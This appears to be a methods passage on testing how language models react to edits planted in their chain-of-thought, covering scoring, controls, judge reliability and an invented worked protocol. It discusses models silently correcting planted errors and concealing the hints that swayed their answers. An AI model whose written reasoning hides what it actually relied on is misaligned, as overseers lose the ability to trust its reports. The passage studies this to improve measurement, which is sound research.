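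On problems within that range, a model could produce the right answer however an editor changed its text, because it may never have needed the text. A right answer would therefore not show that the model had recovered from the edit. It also would not show that the model makes no use of its text ordinarily, since a model that can solve a problem silently may still rely on its working when it writes any. Nikankin and colleagues partly avoided this difficulty by using only problems that their models usually failed without reasoning, but such problems are becoming harder to find for the strongest models. Editing activations could reach silent reasoning in principle, but outside researchers cannot do this to closed models.

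### When an artificial edit is the better test

Artificial edits take much less compute than resampling. At 100 continuations per sentence, measuring every sentence in a 100-sentence chain takes 10,000 continuations, even before any repeated removals. Macar and colleagues describe this amount of compute as the main limitation of their method. A handwritten sentence can go into any chain without a search. But using handwritten edits to decide where to resample in a decision task would be risky, because Macar and colleagues' handwritten sentences had little effect at the same positions where resampled ones had a large effect.

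Artificial edits also give the researcher more control than resampling does. A researcher can insert the same false fact at the same point for every model, whereas two resampled sentences that both express doubt may differ in other ways that affect the answer. Resampling also cannot easily produce text that a model would almost never write, so a researcher studying how a model handles a rare arithmetic error may have to insert one.

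In ordinary use, models also have to work with text that they would not have written. A search tool may return the wrong page, a program may report success after failing, or another model may supply a faulty draft. A developer testing whether an agent can cope with such faults should include the model's reaction to unexpected text in the measurement, and should make the edit resemble the real fault in content, format and position. An error that would come from a tool should go in the tool's message, because a model that corrects a false statement from someone else may accept the same statement when it appears in its own turn.

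## Measuring damage that accuracy misses

After an edit, a model can still give correct answers even if its written reasoning no longer supports them or it needs far more text to reach them. Most experiments so far measured damage by counting correct answers. Some then turned those counts into a summary score that barely changes even when there is a real increase in wrong answers.

### Five right answers out of eight

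Von Recum and colleagues counted a model as robust on an edited chain if at least five of its eight continuations reached the right answer. If each continuation is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(8, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁸⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 5, 6, 7, 8

where C(8, k) is the number of ways to pick k of the eight continuations. The researchers also used a strict score, which requires all eight to be right, and a lenient one, which requires only one.

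| Accuracy per continuation | At least five right | All eight right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 43.0% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 94.4% | 16.8% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 80.6% | 5.8% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 36.3% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

If an edit makes one in ten continuations fail, the majority score drops by only half a point. The near-perfect scores that von Recum and colleagues report are therefore compatible with that failure rate.

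The table assumes that the edit affects every problem equally. If a model always solves half of the problems and solves the other half 40 percent of the time, its accuracy is again 70 percent, but only 59 percent of the problems pass. A majority score therefore doesn't determine the underlying accuracy. The researchers also report standard deviations, but these add no information because the mean of a pass-or-fail score determines its standard deviation. For example, a mean of 0.932 gives √(0.932 × 0.068) = 0.25, which matches the reported value. Publishing the number of correct continuations for each problem would let readers calculate the accuracy.

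### Testing only on solved problems

Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine of their models had solved. Such a filter can hide much of the harm an edit does. Suppose there are 500 easy problems, which each model solves 95 percent of the time, and 500 hard ones, which each model solves half the time. If every model gets one attempt, the filter keeps 0.95⁹ = 63 percent of the easy problems (315) and 0.5⁹ = 0.2 percent of the hard ones (1). If an edit then lowers accuracy by 2 points on easy problems and 30 points on hard ones, the average loss is 16 points over all 1,000 problems but only about 2 points over those the filter kept. Real models tend to succeed on the same problems, so more of the hard problems would pass the filter, but these would mostly be the easier ones in that group.

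Selecting problems the model has already solved can also make a harmless edit look harmful. If a single model attempts the same 1,000 problems once, it solves about 475 easy and 250 hard ones. On a second attempt at those 725 problems, without any edit, it gets about 79 percent right. A researcher who compared edited runs with the original 100 percent would blame the edit for a loss of about 20 points. Li and Goyal largely avoided this by requiring eight right answers in eight attempts.

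Measurements of length have the same weakness. Von Recum and colleagues discarded unfinished chains and the longest 2 percent, then compared each continuation with an original chain that ended in a right answer. A new, unedited run would probably be longer on average than those originals, so some of the reported overhead may not come from the edits.

### Other measures

Studies of edited reasoning have used several measures besides accuracy, and each has a different blind spot.

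| Measure | Damage it can reveal | Damage it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of premises, and whether the answer follows from them | Invented premises and unsupported answers | Sound working that the model did not use |
| Contradiction between steps | A later line that conflicts with an earlier one | A false line that everything afterwards agrees with |
| Extra length | The cost of recovery, and loops | A silent return to the right answer, which takes no extra text |
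| Rate of doubt | Loss of checking, as after a paraphrase | Doubt that never leads back to the problem |
| Distance from unedited continuations | A change in the mix of answers or plans | Faults that the edited and unedited text share |
| Time until the effect fades | Disruption that persists over many steps | A brief change that redirects everything after it |
| Disclosure | Explanations that leave out the edit | Incoherent working under an honest explanation |
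| Detection and resistance | Failure to notice an edit, or to move away from it | A contradiction that resisting the edit creates |

The distance from unedited continuations is the least intuitive of these measures. Suppose that, without an edit, 80 percent of a model's answers to the two-digit problem are the correct 64, and the other 20 percent are spread evenly over ten wrong numbers, at 2 percent each. After an edit, 80 percent are still 64, but the other 20 percent are all 61. Accuracy is unchanged, but the KL divergence that Macar and colleagues used to score a sentence's importance is 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.02) = 0.46, because 61 is now ten times as common as before.

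With real samples, even two batches of unedited continuations will differ slightly, so the effect of an edit has to be measured relative to that difference. The formula gives infinity if an answer appears in the edited continuations but never in the unedited ones. Adding a small count to every possible answer prevents this.

### Scoring whether each step follows

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) compares the positions a model takes in different parts of its output. The test put a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the reasoning of 12 open-weight models. It has 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. A judge model, OpenAI's o3, recorded which answer the reasoning, the explanation and the final answer each supported. An output is consistent if this position changes only after the model points out a specific flaw in the earlier text, or never changes.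 In the two-digit problem, writing "So N = 64" directly under the altered line "8N = 488" would be inconsistent unless the model first wrote something like "Wait, line 3 has a sign error."

Their overall measure, faithfulness, also requires the inserted argument to change the position of the reasoning or the answer. The models met all the requirements in 50.3 percent of cases. This is a poor estimate of how often models escape damage, because a model that openly rejects the flawed argument and returns to its usual answer counts as unfaithful. The consistency requirement is more useful by itself, and inconsistent output after the insertion was the main cause of failure. Faithfulness was lowest in code (24 percent) and mathematics (28 percent), compared with 70 percent in law. Han, Lee and Do think this is because a model has to fix a wrong step in code or mathematics before it can finish,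 and often does so without mentioning it.

Accuracy and faithfulness had almost no relationship after adjusting for differences between models and tasks (a correlation of 0.09, with a 95 percent interval from −0.14 to 0.31). This is partly due to the test's design, because a model that coherently follows the planted argument is faithful but gets the answer wrong. Still, accuracy cannot be used as a substitute for measuring consistency in this kind of test.

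A finer method is to score each step for coherence, meaning whether it follows logically from the earlier ones. In *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics teaching experts label every step of 200 solutions this way. Model judges then labelled the same steps, seeing only the question and the text up to that point, so that a good ending could not make an early gap look harmless. GPT-4o agreed with the experts on 90 percent of steps in school problems and 84 percent in competition problems.

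Those percentages overstate how well the judges detect incoherence, because most steps are coherent and a judge that approved every step would also score well. The macro-F1 score, which gives coherent and incoherent steps equal weight, was 0.77 for school problems and 0.70 for competition problems. Hiding the later steps barely changed how well the larger judges scored coherence, though it made most judges more accurate about whether a step was correct. The solutions came from older mathematics models that write short, tidy working, so judges may do worse on long chains with many false starts.

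Coherence seems distinct from correctness. Among school-problem solutions that contained an invalid step, 52 percent of those whose steps were all relevant and coherent still reached the right answer, compared with 24 percent of the others.

Logic software can do part of the judge's work. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate each step into a formula, which a solver then checks against the formulas from earlier steps. If the new formula neither follows from the earlier ones nor contradicts them, the language model proposes missing premises from the question, a source document or common knowledge, and the solver checks again.

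In the two-digit problem, the solver would reject the planted line "8N = 488", because the line above it implies 8N = 512. But VeriCoT leaves rejected steps out of its record, so it would then accept the silent correction "So N = 64", which follows from the line above the error. Keeping the planted line in the record would not help, because it contradicts the line above, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. To detect that the answer doesn't follow from the planted line, a researcher would have to check it against that line alone.

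VeriCoT also cannot verify most ordinary reasoning. In its tests, 45 percent of chains passed on logic puzzles, 25 percent on biomedical questions and 15 percent on tax law, although the model answered 76 to 81 percent of the questions correctly. A failed check may mean only that the software could not translate a step. When a chain did pass, its answer was right 84 to 94 percent of the time, but that doesn't establish that people would call the reasoning sound.

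Two newer methods address other weaknesses. *SymDiag* (2026) describes translating each step in two ways and flagging steps where the translations conflict. When a step does not follow, the solver can supply a counterexample, a set of values that fits the earlier steps but makes the new one false. *SymStep* (2026) argues for checking claims one at a time, because a check on a finished chain comes after later steps have built on the error. That is sensible for preventing mistakes, but in a study of what an edit does, the check should wait until the chain is finished, since feeding corrections back to the model would be another mid-stream edit.

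Unedited reasoning also needs to be scored, whatever the method, because it can be flawed too. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), 66 of 996 correct answers (6.6 percent) came with poor reasoning, even without editing. Some of these may be lucky guesses, which are more likely when a few answers are very common. In von Recum and colleagues' mathematics problems, 20 answers originally accounted for 53 percent of the problems, so the researchers kept at most 20 problems with any one answer.

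### Controls

Edited and unedited reasoning can differ for reasons other than the content of the edit. Each control below tests for one of these reasons.

| Control | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| No edit: stop at the same point, delete the rest and resume | The model would have failed or written more anyway, or restarting it caused the change |
| On-policy replacement | The model reacted to text it would not have written |
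| Harmless edit of equal length | Any insertion of that size would have had the same effect |
| Random vector of equal size | Any push that strong would have disturbed the model |
| Text arguing for the answer the model already favours | Any inserted argument, for either side, would have made the model change its answer |

An unedited restart would show, for example, whether the 404 percent growth in Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus's chains after a correct step was an artefact.

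For an on-policy replacement, researchers need some way to tell how natural the new text is. Nikankin and colleagues rate shortened chains on a scale that could also serve here. It uses perplexity (PPL), which is higher when a model finds text more surprising:

attainability = 1 − (PPL(text) − PPL(full chain)) / (PPL(immediate answer) − PPL(full chain))

A score of 1 means the text is as natural as the model's own full chain, and 0 means it is as surprising as an immediate answer to a hard problem. The required score was at least 0.8. Macar and colleagues found that even probable insertions were less effective than resampled ones, so a high score does not guarantee that a replacement behaves like the model's own text.

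An edit labelled harmless or harmful has to match that label, and von Recum and colleagues' paraphrases and wrong steps did not always do so. Han, Lee and Do checked, among other things, whether each of their 8,499 planted arguments was misleading enough and led to one specific wrong answer, and they removed 1,313. Wang and colleagues discarded inserted text if another model could not identify which option it supported.

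Controls should also use the same problems as the main test. Cox and colleagues steered toward the wrong answer on questions the model had answered correctly, but they tested random vectors on 50 randomly chosen questions, including some the model had got wrong. Models are probably less sure of their wrong answers, so random vectors may have flipped those more easily. If so, the true gap in how often the answer vector and a random one flip answers is larger than they reported.

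Studies differ in how they handle inserted text that supports the model's usual answer. Wang and colleagues used it as a control, to measure how often a model abandons its preference when nothing opposes it. Han, Lee and Do excluded such cases, because a model that keeps its answer after reading an argument for it may have followed the argument or ignored it. Both choices are reasonable, since the control helps measure resistance and the exclusion helps measure influence.

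### How far to trust a model judge

Language models produce most of the labels behind these measures. Researchers often report how well a judge agrees with people using Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate that chance would produce. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

People often disagree about whether reasoning is coherent. In *Beg to Differ* (2025), a study of reasoning in several languages, human annotators reached a kappa of only 0.39 on logical coherence. In *MiraMind* (2025), which covers reasoning about mental health, a model judge agreed perfectly with people on coherence, but the sample was only 70 chains. The two human evaluators had also settled their disagreements by discussion first, so the judge was compared with more consistent labels.

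| Source | What the labels describe | Who agreed with whom | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Recum and colleagues | Whether a sentence expresses doubt | Model and human majority | 0.87 |
| Han, Lee and Do | Which answer a passage supports | Model and people | 0.92 |
| Han, Lee and Do | Whether the model identified a flaw | Model and people | 0.70 |
| *MiraMind* | Logical coherence | Model and people | 1.00 |
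| *MiraMind* | Whether the steps are adequate | Model and people | 0.48 |
| *Beg to Differ* | Logical coherence | People | 0.39 |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether the model resisted an edit | Two models | 0.92 |

The figure for resistance compares GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges. The result does not depend much on which one is used, but both could misread the same hedged answer in the same way.

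A judge's verdicts can also change between runs. When Cox and colleagues ran their judge again, it gave the same verdict on false premises 92.0 percent of the time and on whether the conclusion followed 89.5 percent of the time. The final label depends on both verdicts, so it was less stable than either. The judge was also given the correct answer alongside the model's wrong one, which might have made it more likely to find fault with the reasoning.

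The doubt classifier shows how a high kappa can mislead. In von Recum and colleagues' check, it caught 99.5 percent of doubtful sentences but also flagged 12 percent of the others. Half of the sentences in the check were doubtful, so these false alarms did little damage to the kappa. In ordinary reasoning, doubt is much rarer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to correct for such errors using the judge's sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) and specificity (the share of other cases it correctly leaves alone). The standard correction is

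true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The classifier flagged 15.3 percent of sentences in unedited chains as expressing doubt. Corrected for the error rates from the check, the share is (0.153 + 0.88 − 1) / (0.995 + 0.88 − 1), or about 4 percent. At that rate, only about a quarter of the flagged sentences would actually express doubt, and the kappa on such text would be about 0.35.

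Even the corrected figure is uncertain. The classifier flagged 6.8 percent of sentences in paraphrased chains, which is below its supposed false-alarm rate, so the same formula gives a negative amount of doubt. The classifier's error rate must therefore differ between kinds of text. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying one set of error rates to two models if the judge is better at assessing one of them, and the same caution applies to edited and unedited text from a single model. Doubt probably does rise after an edit, since the jump is sudden and fades within a few sentences, but the sizes of this rise and of the fall after a paraphrase are uncertain.

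Judges sometimes disagree because they are measuring different things. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) took 10,276 answers that open-weight models had changed to match a misleading hint and measured how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate was 74.4 percent using a search for set phrases, 82.6 percent using the same search followed by a panel of three language models, and 69.7 percent using Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge.

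The gap was largest for hints that appealed to someone's opinion, where the panel method found acknowledgement in 97.3 percent of cases and Claude in 53.9 percent. In 883 of their 885 disagreements on these hints, only the panel method found it. Young attributes this to the phrase search accepting any mention of the hint, whereas Claude had to decide whether the model gave it as a reason. The choice of method also changed how the models ranked, with Qwen3.5-27B first of 12 by the panel method and seventh by Claude. Neither definition of acknowledgement is wrong, so labelling more examples would not settle the disagreement, and a disclosure rate means little without the definition behind it.

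A judge that reads only text may be able to tell whether a step follows from the earlier ones but not whether the model relied on it. Nikankin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro which steps a model needed to reach its answer, and it was right at most 60 percent of the time. Classifiers that used the model's activations were right at least 80 percent of the time.

### A worked evaluation of one edit

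There is no established standard for combining these measures and controls. The protocol below combines methods from separate studies, and all of its numbers are invented.

To test an edit in the two-digit problem, the researcher stops the model after "500 + N = 9N − 12", supplies one of four versions of the next line, and samples 200 continuations of each. A judge that doesn't know which line was planted reads every continuation that gives 64 as its final answer and flags any whose working doesn't support it.

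| Next line | Right answers | Right answers flagged as unsupported | Median tokens to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit: "So 8N = 512." | 190 of 200 | 10 of 190 (5%) | 60 |
| On-policy replacement: "So 500 + 12 = 8N." | 189 of 200 | 9 of 189 (5%) | 64 |
| Harmless edit: "So 512 = 8N." | 191 of 200 | 10 of 191 (5%) | 63 |
| Planted error: "So 8N = 488." | 190 of 200 | 80 of 190 (42%) | 170 |

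The harmless edit also supports the model's usual answer, so it serves as two of the controls. The random vector isn't needed because nobody has modified the activations.

Accuracy is 95 percent with and without the error. At that rate, eight continuations would almost always include at least five right answers, so the majority score would not change either.

To check the judge, people label 100 supported and 100 unsupported right answers from all four versions. The judge flags 90 of the unsupported answers and 5 of the supported ones. Corrected for these error rates, the share of unsupported answers after the planted error is (0.421 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 44 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 34 to 53 percent. Without an edit, the corrected share is close to zero, so nearly all of the 5 percent in the first row is false alarms.

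The planted error also adds about 110 tokens to the median continuation, while the two correct replacements add 3 or 4, probably because the model often stops to find and repair the bad line. Results might differ on other problems, so a full study would repeat the test on many, including some that the model usually fails. Given these numbers, a developer who needs only the final answer could tolerate the error and the extra text, but a teacher would need to check the working before giving it to students.
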